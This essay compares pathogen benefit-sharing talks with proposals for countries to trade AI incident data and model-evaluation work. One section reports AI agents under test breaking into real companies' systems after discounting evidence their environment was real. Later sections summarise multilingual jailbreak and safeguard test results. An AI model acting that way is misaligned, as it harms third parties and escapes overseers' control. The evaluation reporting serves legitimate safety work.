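The Nagoya Protocol relies mostly on separate agreements between a country and each user. These have brought in much less money than governments hoped for when they signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992. It is harder to establish whether the protocol has also slowed research. People usually cite particular delays and scientists' complaints that they could not tell whose permission they needed. Those complaints deserve some weight because permit statistics do not include researchers who gave up on getting a permit.

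Measuring the protocol's effect on research would require comparing similar research in countries with and without access rules, and tracking sequences as well as samples. Counting samples before and after a country adopts the rules would not be enough. Shipments might fall because the rules deterred researchers, or because researchers had started to work from published sequences. They might also appear to rise because the rules made laboratories record shipments that they had previously sent informally. The size of the effect remains uncertain without a fuller comparison, but a country considering a similar rule for AI data should expect some lost or delayed work.

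### Two models for sharing dangerous pathogens

The same problem has held up the Pandemic Agreement, the binding treaty that WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025. They postponed its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (the PABS annex), and the agreement cannot take effect without it. African countries and the European Union each put forward a detailed proposal in July 2026, and *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) compares the two.

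Suppose a laboratory in Kampala finds a new virus in a hospital patient and sequences it. Under the Africa Group's proposed "federated model" of access, the sequence stays on a server in Uganda or at a regional centre. A vaccine company must already have registered with a central catalogue, which passes its request to that server. Before it learns anything, the company must accept a data access agreement with the Ugandan or regional centre and sign a contract with the WHO to donate 10% of any product it develops and supply another 10% at cost. The analysis then runs on the server, and the company receives the results but not the sequence.

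Under the EU's "hybrid model", the physical sample would go to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories. But the system would be "non-exclusive", so the Kampala scientists could also publish the sequence on other platforms, including some that allow anonymous downloads. Companies and other users would still have legally binding duties, which would vary with the type of user and with whether the WHO had declared an international health emergency or a pandemic.

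Both sides say they want fast sharing and fair benefits, but they disagree about excludability, meaning whether a holder can keep others from using a genetic sequence. The federated model would control a sequence like a physical sample, with one holder who gives access only to users who have signed an agreement. The hybrid model is based on the assumption that nobody can restrict access this way, and that trying to would slow down the scientists who are meant to stop the outbreak.

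Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, an advocacy body, defends the hybrid model because it reflects what scientists do. They used several platforms in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. GenBank lets anyone download data without registering, GISAID restricts access, and the newer Pathoplexus lets scientists choose between immediate open release and a period of restricted use. Finch still wants enforceable duties to share benefits, and "persistent identifiers", which are permanent labels that would help people follow the data. These labels are useful only while they stay attached, and someone can copy the letters of a sequence without them.

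### How much control would the federated model give?

In response to the criticism that its system would be slow, the African proposal cites the European Genomic Data Infrastructure, which it says links 22 countries in a similar way and answers a query in about 5 to 30 minutes. This is good evidence that the computing need not take long, but weaker evidence about the whole process, because the slow part of the influenza system has been agreeing contracts. Companies could sign in advance, but a company that had not expected to work on the new virus might have to start negotiating during an outbreak.

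The comparison is also imperfect in a more basic way, because the European system deals with human genomes, which differ from person to person, while the same virus can be sequenced from patients in different countries. The Ugandan server would hold the only copy of the sequence until an infected traveller reached a hospital whose scientists chose to upload it to GenBank instead. For a virus that spreads quickly between people, that could happen within days. Uganda would therefore have the most leverage at the start of an outbreak, when each day of delay does the most damage.

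A vaccine designer eventually needs the genetic sequence itself, or at least the part for the piece of the virus that the vaccine imitates. If "only the results leave", the results must include that part of the sequence, or the company cannot make the vaccine. Once the company has the sequence, Uganda depends on the contract rather than the server. The arrangement is much more convincing for surveillance questions, such as whether a mutation has appeared in three neighbouring countries, because the answer is useful without the underlying data.

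The federated model would still work better for rare pathogens that stay in one region and for slow outbreaks. It would also let contributors see who had requested their data, which anonymous databases cannot do. But it can't guarantee that a company will have to sign an agreement before working on a fast-moving pandemic virus unless nearly every country with the virus keeps to the same rules. A country might depart from those rules out of generosity, or because it had made a separate deal, such as the bilateral specimen agreements the United States has been seeking.

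### The talks after November 2026

Negotiators have narrowed some of the gaps. After their September session, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that they were converging on four steps. A country that detects a pathogen would identify it and assess the risk, notify the WHO, make the sample and sequence available through designated bodies, and attach persistent identifiers to both. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions in the talks.

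The negotiators had not agreed whether these steps would be legal duties. Many countries, especially developed ones, wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. The EU feared that a government might otherwise find a dangerous virus and not report it because it posed no active risk. Other governments wanted a risk assessment first, because their scientists may find new viruses in remote animal populations that pose no immediate danger to people.

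They also disagreed about when benefits should begin. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause only a regional epidemic, but would not promise medical products at that stage. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan's organisation that without contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share. The delegate has a point about incentives, because a country that reports an outbreak may face travel bans at once, as South Africa did after reporting the Omicron variant in 2021, and may never receive a reward that is tied to a pandemic.

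The ninth session ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and ended without agreement. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, nevertheless reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the target for finalizing the annex, two years after governments adopted the main agreement. Meanwhile, there is still no global system of this kind for new pathogens other than influenza.

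### Should access and benefits be separate?

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns on medicines and intellectual property, thinks negotiators should separate access to pathogen data from benefit-sharing. It wants the data to be shared widely and quickly, and to be easy to combine with other data. It also predicts that researchers will often get a pathogen or its sequence outside the PABS system. Companies that did so would have little reason to commit part of their production. Cullinan reports that KEI would instead have governments require any manufacturer that wanted to register or sell pandemic products to show a binding contract with the WHO on access to them, wherever its data came from.

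This proposal is clever because it has governments bargain with market approval instead of sequence data. A company can find a sequence in many places, but it cannot lawfully sell a vaccine in a country whose regulator refuses approval. Nobody has to trace the data either, because a company identifies itself when it applies for approval. On the first three of the five conditions, market approval is a much stronger basis for a bargain than sequence data.

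Its weakness is that governments with large markets hold most of the control. If only small or poor countries adopted the rule, a company might not apply to sell there, and a regulator that enforced it during a pandemic would be keeping vaccine from its own people. The rule needs Europe, the United States and other large buyers, whose citizens would have to give up some of the early supply. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so it is unlikely to make a WHO contract a condition of sale.

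The Africa Group rejects the separation. Algeria, speaking for the group and three other countries at the opening of the November session, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars", as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Algeria warned that contributors would not trust a system that built in access but left benefits to convenience. Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, responded to the argument that companies can find sequences elsewhere. It said that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access under agreed rules.

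Pakistan's answer works for a company that fears a lawsuit, since a firm about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a vaccine may well sign a contract to secure its right to the data. The answer works less well if no court will punish the use of an openly published sequence, and the hybrid model would leave such sequences available.

Third World Network criticizes the hybrid model, but its criticism is also relevant to KEI's proposal. Its coordinator, Sangeeta Shashikant, told Cullinan that a route without benefit conditions, or with anonymous access to data, would violate Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, which puts access and benefits on an equal footing. She also argued that the federated model would help developing countries build the sequence-sharing systems they lack. The legal argument matters to negotiators because their annex has to fit the treaty. But it doesn't show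 that companies would sign, and KEI could reply that its rule delivers the Article 12 benefits more reliably.

Some legal scholars make a broader objection that would apply even if every company signed. They argue that a country's fair treatment in a pandemic should not depend on whether it shares its viruses. A trade makes governments and companies that face a common threat bargain against each other for better terms. It may also fail as an incentive, because distribution by need does not reward a country for sending more samples, and a rich country with its own factories may not need the WHO's share. If the WHO did reward the countries that shared most, it would favour those that already had good laboratories.

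These scholars would first build a system that distributes vaccine fairly whoever supplied the virus, so that poorer countries would not need to withhold samples to bargain for it. The order is sensible, but it requires vaccine-producing countries to make binding promises without getting anything specific in return. The delay to the American donation in 2009 is a reason to doubt such promises. Indonesia, speaking for a cross-regional Group for Equity at the November session, said that no country wanted its pandemic response to "depend on charity". Governments that share this view can accept the scholars' moral argument and still refuse to give up the link between samples and vaccine until the vaccine is secured.

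## AI incident data as the contribution

An AI incident record is as easy to copy as a genetic sequence but harder to obtain. A laboratory can sequence a virus from any infected patient, but an incident record exists only if someone notices a harm, connects it to an AI system and writes it down. In many countries, no one is responsible for doing this.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published widely cited definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

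EU law sets a higher threshold for what counts as an incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not.

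California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets an even higher bar. It covers "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single event.

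Suppose 10,000 Kenyans each lose $40 to the Swahili phone script in the earlier example. Each theft is an incident under the OECD's definition. But a $40 loss is hardly serious harm to property under the EU's definition, and the $400,000 total is 1/2,500 of California's damage threshold. The stricter definitions therefore leave out many of the harms that a country without frontier developers is best placed to see.

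### Who holds each part of a useful report

To fix a failure, an engineer needs to know the model and version, the setting, what the user asked, what the model answered, what harm followed, and why, but usually no one has all of this information.

The cause of an AI incident often becomes clear only when somebody combines information from several parties. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer knows which version was used and has the requests and answers. A deployer, such as a bank, knows what instructions it gave its AI assistant, which customer records the assistant could read, and whether staff checked its answers. Victims, fraud desks and police see the harm, and a regulator may be the only body that sees the same harm at several companies.

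*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems but may keep it internal.

The OECD has tried to standardise what a report contains. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version, the country and the steps to reproduce the failure are optional. Making them optional is sensible because victims may have to fill in the form, and they seldom know which model wrote a script. But a report with only the mandatory fields may contain little that a developer can use.

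### When models under test entered real systems

The hardest recent cases began during capability tests. In July 2026, Britain's AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during such tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI recorded nineteen of these events across ten test runs.

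Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it wrote that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had entered three companies' systems. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a case of its own.

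Whoever runs a test normally has a log of what the model does, and so has the best chance of being the first to know that it has broken into another system. The owner of that system may notice an intruder, but has no particular reason to suspect a language model in someone else's laboratory. The July accounts all came from organisations that build or test models, not from the victims.

The law may not have required even that much disclosure. A break-in that injures nobody, causes no catastrophe and involves no deception of the developer appears to fall outside California's definition. The EU's AI Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A simulation that accidentally reaches the real world does not clearly belong in either category.

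A country whose companies were among the victims could have completed the record by finding out which files the model reached, whether they contained residents' personal data, and what the clean-up cost. It could also have helped to check whether the disclosures were complete. If its cybersecurity agency kept a list of unexplained intrusions from the same weeks, developers could search their test logs for matches. Neither side could run this check alone, because developers don't know which intrusions remain unexplained and the agency doesn't have the logs.

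Britain has no frontier developer under Schwab and colleagues' definition, so AISI's nineteen events show that a country without one can produce incident data about the most capable models. But Britain produced this data by running the tests, which very few countries can do, rather than by collecting reports from victims.

### Who must report, and who sees the reports

Several routes now exist for incident data, and most were not designed to inform other countries.

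| Route | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Do foreign governments see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that puts the system on the EU market | The authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | At most 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Not automatically outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The developer | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code | Not automatically outside the EU |
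| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only what the office publishes |
| OECD common framework | Nobody has to | National bodies that adopt it; the OECD plans to add it to its public monitor | No deadline | Yes, for what the monitor publishes |
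| Public databases | Volunteers | The database's editors | No deadline | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, by agreement | One another | Unpublished | No known route |

The reporting duty for high-risk systems is the most detailed. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other cases. The reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, even if the company that sold the system does not yet know about it. National authorities must then notify the Commission immediately.

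For now, however, this duty has little to apply to, because the EU's 2026 "Digital Omnibus" amendments postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The separate duty on developers of the most capable models already applies. Under the code of practice, signatories must also update the AI Office on an incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

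A Kenyan regulator would not automatically receive any of these reports. But Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. A benefit-sharing bargain could therefore offer access to EU incident reports without a change to the Act, if the Commission were willing. The bargain would also need a rule for deciding which cases to pass on. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, observe that nobody has operational criteria for when an incident should go beyond national handling.

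Developers also exchange some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats to members' models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the agreement is used, and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such data with other companies. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked industry, government and civil-society leaders to rank proposals for securing AI, and sharing information and incidents ranked second in importance.

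Most countries without frontier developers have weak duties to report AI incidents, or none. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Eight (Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates) had no duty to report serious incidents. Outside the EU, none had a binding duty in force on the companies that build AI systems. Kenya has only promised to create a reporting channel. Even where duties exist, each organisation reports on its own model or service, and no body is responsible for noticing when the same failure appears in several.

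Near misses are the largest gap in the law, since none of the 20 jurisdictions requires anyone to report them. The EU code lets the developer decide whether a near miss is important enough to act on. South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial companies is more demanding, because it calls for a report even when there is only a concern that an incident may occur.

### Where recorded incidents come from

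Governments publish little incident data, so researchers mostly rely on public databases. One of the main ones, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The rise may reflect more harm, more attention or both.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as they stood in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents, and its most common sources were British and American news outlets, led by the Guardian. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 46.9% were listed under the United States, 6.5% under Britain and 5.9% under China. India, with about 18% of the world's people, had 2.3%. No African or Latin American country was among those listed most often.

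These shares exaggerate the geographical gap somewhat, because AIAAIC's country field can record where an incident originated as well as where it had its main effect. Harm done abroad by an American company's chatbot may therefore count as an American incident. The figures are also more than two years old, but newer research describes the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely mainly on English-language sources. The study did not record where the incidents happened, so it cannot measure the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that media-based databases over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries.

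*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how so many incidents go missing from databases. Before an incident enters a database, somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who will report it. Whoever runs the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Losses compound across these six stages. If half of the incidents reaching each stage got through it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

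The Kenyan fraud passes the first stage but may well fail the second. If it passes both, the only report may be a Swahili radio item, which a database built on English-language news would probably miss. A small count for East Africa is therefore a poor measure of how much harm occurs there. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are hard to count anywhere because there may be no single event to report.

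### Does a country without frontier developers hold anything they lack?

The argument for counting incident data as a contribution starts with the fact that AI developers cannot see what happens after a conversation ends. A developer can see that somebody asked for a phone script, but not the calls, the victims or the losses. If the request looked innocent, such as one for a training script for a bank's call centre, the log may contain no sign of harm. The developer would need the fraud desk's file to tell which of millions of ordinary-looking requests was part of a crime.

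Deployers add details that never reach the developer's servers. A hospital may know that a doctor followed a wrong answer, that a nurse caught the error before it hurt a patient, or that staff had stopped checking the AI's answers. The error the nurse caught is a near miss, which probably nobody has a legal duty to report.

The case is strongest for open-weight models, because only the deployer can have logs. A criminal who runs such a model privately is unlikely to keep useful logs, so the only evidence may come from victims.

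The case against treating incident data as the contribution is also substantial. For hosted models, the developer already has the most informative record and can search it for misuse anywhere in the world. The Future of Life Institute lists public OpenAI reports on shutting down an Iranian influence operation and a Google report on how scammers and state-aligned groups misused Gemini. A developer can also hire Swahili-speaking investigators to look into fraud in Kenya. In the 2026 break-ins, the most important logs belonged to the testers.

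The countries in question may also have little incident data to share. Adams and colleagues found that fewer than one in five governments disclose their own use of AI. A ministry that cannot say where it uses AI is unlikely to have good records of AI failures. India has strong rules on cybersecurity and data protection, but *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) finds that they leave significant gaps on AI risks in its telephone networks and that companies have little incentive to report. Most of the records that do exist belong to banks, hospitals and telecom companies, not to the government that would sign a bargain.

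On balance, Kenya can offer data that developers lack on the consequences of AI use and on open-weight models, but mostly not on what hosted models did. Neither Kenya nor the developer has much of the valuable data yet. The fraud desk could collect it by asking victims to save the recordings, looking for scripts that recur across cases and sending samples to someone who can test them against different models.

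### Could a country trade its incident data?

Finished incident records do badly on the five conditions for a bargain. A government can keep a fraud file confidential, but it cannot stop victims from talking to journalists. Substitutes are also common. If the same weakness in a model lets criminals defraud people in both Kenya and Tanzania, a Tanzanian report may be as useful as a Kenyan one. Tracing a report's influence is harder still, because a developer can adjust a filter after reading it without any outward sign of what prompted the change. A numbered receipt would at least prove that the developer had the report.

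The most natural benefit is the repair. A developer can repair a hosted model quickly, because one change protects every user, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Kenya's data are thus hardest to replace for the models that the developer is least able to repair. Any bargain over open-weight incidents would need to offer something else, such as money or help with local defences.

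Delay is the biggest obstacle to trading a finished record. While the two sides negotiate, the scam continues, and most of the early victims are Kenyan. A threat to withhold the record would therefore be hard to believe, and carrying it out would mainly hurt the country that made it.

A promise to produce future records meets the same conditions better. Journalists can't leak records that don't exist yet, and few outsiders can do the fraud desk's work for it. Both sides can settle the terms before anyone is in danger, as the WHO does with vaccine makers. The developer, or a fund that several developers pay into, would finance a small team at the fraud desk, and the team would report what it found without negotiating over each case. Kenya's leverage would come from its ability to stop doing this extra work, so it would not have to hide a known danger. That leverage is modest because Kenya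 has its own reasons to investigate fraud. The payer would also still need a way to tell honest reporting from padding or concealment.

The work doesn't necessarily require a new institution. Schwab and colleagues describe how Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told the companies it supervises to file a report when generative AI or deepfakes raise a suspicion. The companies file these reports through the existing system, and the authority can pick out the ones that involve AI. Kenyan mobile-money companies already have to report suspicious transactions, so a first version could be an extra field on the reporting form, with training for the people who fill it in.

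## Taking part in model evaluations as the contribution

A tester can ask a model for a Swahili phone scam script before the model goes on sale and tell the developer how it responded, whereas a fraud desk can report a scam only after it has reached someone. Some developers give government testers early access to their models in return for this kind of help, so evaluation is the part of AI monitoring where something like a bargain already exists.

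### What an outside tester adds

Native speakers notice things that translation software and automated graders miss. In one international test, models asked in Farsi for top-secret defence information refused to reveal any. But the automated grader accepted one answer even though it ended by recommending messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram, for passing such information on.

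Whether an answer is harmful also depends on local law. The same test included a request about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, to see whether models would help a user infringe copyright. The Canadian grader pointed out that the poem came out of copyright in Canada in 2016, so copying it there would be legal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) gives a more serious example, in which an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may give real help to an attacker in a country with few controls on access to biological materials.

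A public institute can publish an unwelcome result, which a contractor working for the developer may not be free to do. Its government can also grant legal access to the local records and systems that some tests need.

### Ten members and what they exchange

Governments do much of their joint testing through the ten-member network of AI safety institutes. Kenya is the only member that is not a rich economy. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and China are outside the network.

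At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

Members contribute translations, graders, test tasks, computing and software. Some of this comes from outside government. Australia drew on five research bodies for one exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In return, members get practice, credit as co-authors and a say in common methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records, for instance, that members agreed evaluations should consider different languages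 and cultures.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It tells testers to check automated grades against human ones, but it doesn't cover tests of safeguards or of AI agents, which made up most of the members' joint work. The guide is also public, so a country can use it without joining the Network.

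### The pilot and the multilingual test

The network's joint testing began with a pilot in November 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a "proof-of-concept". The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba in a test across 14 languages. That test measured the model's abilities but not its safeguards.

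The members turned to safeguards in February 2025, in the exercise that *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes. Singapore and Japan led the work. Testers put up to 699 requests per language to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and some were attempts to make the model break its instructions ("jailbreaking"). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts.

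Singapore ran the models in every language. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Another AI model graded each answer, and a human grader from one of the institutes then checked it. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Every language scored within about 10 to 15% of English. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best non-English language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

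The institutes reported their languages in different ways, so the middle column here does not allow a strict ranking.

| Language | What the human graders found | How often automated and human grades differed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | On crime, privacy and intellectual property, 20% of one model's answers and 8% of the other's were unacceptable | 18.9% |
| Telugu | More invented or meaningless text than in better-resourced languages | 15.0% |
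| Mandarin | Some answers gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions | 10.6% |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, the Farsi answer was unacceptable and the English one acceptable | 8.9% |
| French | Over 90% of answers were acceptable, apart from those to jailbreaking; models refused about 60% of all requests | 8.3% |
| Korean | Of 127 jailbreaking attempts that worked in only one of the two languages, 98 worked in Korean and 29 in English | 6.7% |
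| Swahili | More invented text than in English, and many answers that mixed the two languages | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as common as in English | 5% or less |

These rates come from a single run of two 2024 models, and most languages had few graders. The models often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese requests entirely in English, and in one part of the Japanese test 62% of outputs were in English. A score for Japanese may partly reflect how the model behaves in English. The French graders found that a model sometimes passed only because it had misunderstood the request.

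### The test of AI agents

In July 2025 the network tested AI agents that could use software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The tools were simulated, so a mistake could not move real money. The network added Hindi to the languages tested and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

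The larger of the two models passed 33–57% of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one passed 14–35%, averaging 23%. The larger model did best in English, but the smaller one did not, and there was no consistent pattern across languages.

The pass rates are much lower than in the multilingual test, but some of the failures were harmless, because an agent also failed if it refused a legitimate task or could not use its tools. In English, about 30% of the legitimate tasks ended in execution failures. A gap of two percentage points between languages is only about three tasks.

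### Are safeguards weaker in less-resourced languages?

In these older models, safeguards were somewhat weaker overall outside English, but they did not weaken steadily as languages became rarer. Japanese has plenty of training text, yet it produced some of the worst results. When Japan's institute ran its own jailbreaking test, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23% of the time.

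Newer evidence does not support a general rule that models are less safe outside English either. The Frontier Model Forum cites *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* as evidence that safety can degrade outside English. That is fair for many of the models studied, but others were more vulnerable in English.

The evidence that developers need human graders is better. In one part of the Japanese test, people judged 111 of 800 answers unacceptable, but the automated grader had passed 59 of those 111, more than half. It often passed answers because they opened with a warning, even when harmful content followed.

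Automated graders did even worse when grading agents. They disagreed with human graders on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grading model, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Part of the increase may come from better procedure. The Japanese graders in the earlier exercise could see the automated grades, which may have influenced their own, while the agent test kept human and automated grading separate. Newer grading models may well be more accurate, but someone who reads the language still has to check their grades.

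### Early access in return for expertise

A government institute that tests a model before release offers the developer expertise and credibility. Its staff may include specialists in computer security or biology, some with access to classified information about threats. Customers also trust a favourable finding from a public body more than the company's own. In return, the developer offers early access and technical information, such as how its safeguards work. It may also supply a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

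In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, after getting early access to ChatGPT Agent, the institute had found two new security flaws in it, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). But access alone proves little. Testers who get a model for three days may find nothing because they ran out of time, and the developer can still advertise that a government examined it.

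### Which countries have enough to offer?

Language testing is fairly cheap. Four Kenyan staff are among the co-authors of each of the last two joint reports. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors for a speech recognition study. A South African team tested models in five languages using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Many countries with a good university could do comparable work.

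Far fewer could help test a model for skill in biological weapons or hacking. A tester needs to know both the subject and the language, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that such people are scarce. Export controls may also restrict who can read the test questions.

Other countries can also test models in a country's language without its government's help. The network tested models in Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, and Canada supplied the graders for Farsi and Cantonese. Emigrants can thus substitute, imperfectly, for a government that doesn't take part. Canada had only one Farsi grader, and its translations used formal Farsi, although people often write to chatbots informally.

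Knowledge of local crime is harder to replace. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test. Besides Kenya and the leaders, only France contributed new tasks.

### Testers who never see the results

In an extreme case, a country supplies material for a test and learns little about how to run one. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda collected pregnancy scans from 120 patients for a Spanish study of a medical AI model. The published paper credits ten African co-authors with collecting images, but the team in Spain did all the analysis. The team used one ordinary graphics card, so expensive hardware was not the obstacle to doing the analysis in Africa.

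Kenya has had a better deal, since its staff graded the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises or having a right to repeat the tests later. Singapore ran Kenya's ten fraud tasks on its own platform. The multilingual report also anonymises the models' results, so a Kenyan bank cannot learn from it which model did much worse in Swahili.

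Canada has no record of running models either, so poverty does not fully explain this division of work. Both countries may have chosen their roles. Even so, a country that never sees the results has in effect donated its testers' time. Its people may benefit if the developer fixes the model, but its regulator still can't tell a hospital which product to avoid.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends that each participant lead at least one part of an exercise, including the scoring, and run the models itself. It also recommends giving participants written access terms that last several years and letting them publish separately and reuse the tests. Secrecy limits how much of this is possible. AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive test data. That justifies keeping weapons-related questions confidential, but not preventing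 a country from seeing how models scored in its own language.

### A government that mainly wants the model

Suppose a government with a strong hacking agency offers twenty skilled testers and asks for an unreleased model without safeguards. It says it wants to test whether the model can break into computer networks. The agency could run the test and then use the model against a rival's networks.

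The developer can't know the government's motives, but it can limit what it supplies. A test requires enough runs on a simulated network over a few weeks, on computers the developer controls. It doesn't require a copy of the model or a connection to real systems, so a government that insists on either probably wants more than a test.

An honest institute might still object to these limits, because the developer could watch its secret tests and train the next model to pass them. A neutral host could keep the logs sealed unless someone alleged misuse, but both sides would have to trust the host.

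A government can also have legitimate reasons to want the capability. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for instance, gave selected organisations early use of a model to find and fix software flaws. A government that wants such access should ask for it openly, as a benefit separate from the testing. Otherwise, its institute may soften its findings to avoid losing a model that the rest of the government relies on.

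### Can a country trade its evaluation work?

Evaluation work meets the five conditions for a bargain better than finished incident records do, because a contributor can withhold work it has not yet done, as it can with future incident reports. But the developer can hire Swahili speakers privately. The Frontier Model Forum recommends commissioning native-speaking experts, and hiring them will usually be quicker than making a deal with a government. Kenya therefore has almost no leverage if it offers only grades and translations.

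The developer cannot buy Kenya's legal permission to test a live public system, or an assessment from a body it doesn't pay. The forum calls AI safety institutes "natural partners", partly because they can provide secure infrastructure for sensitive tests.

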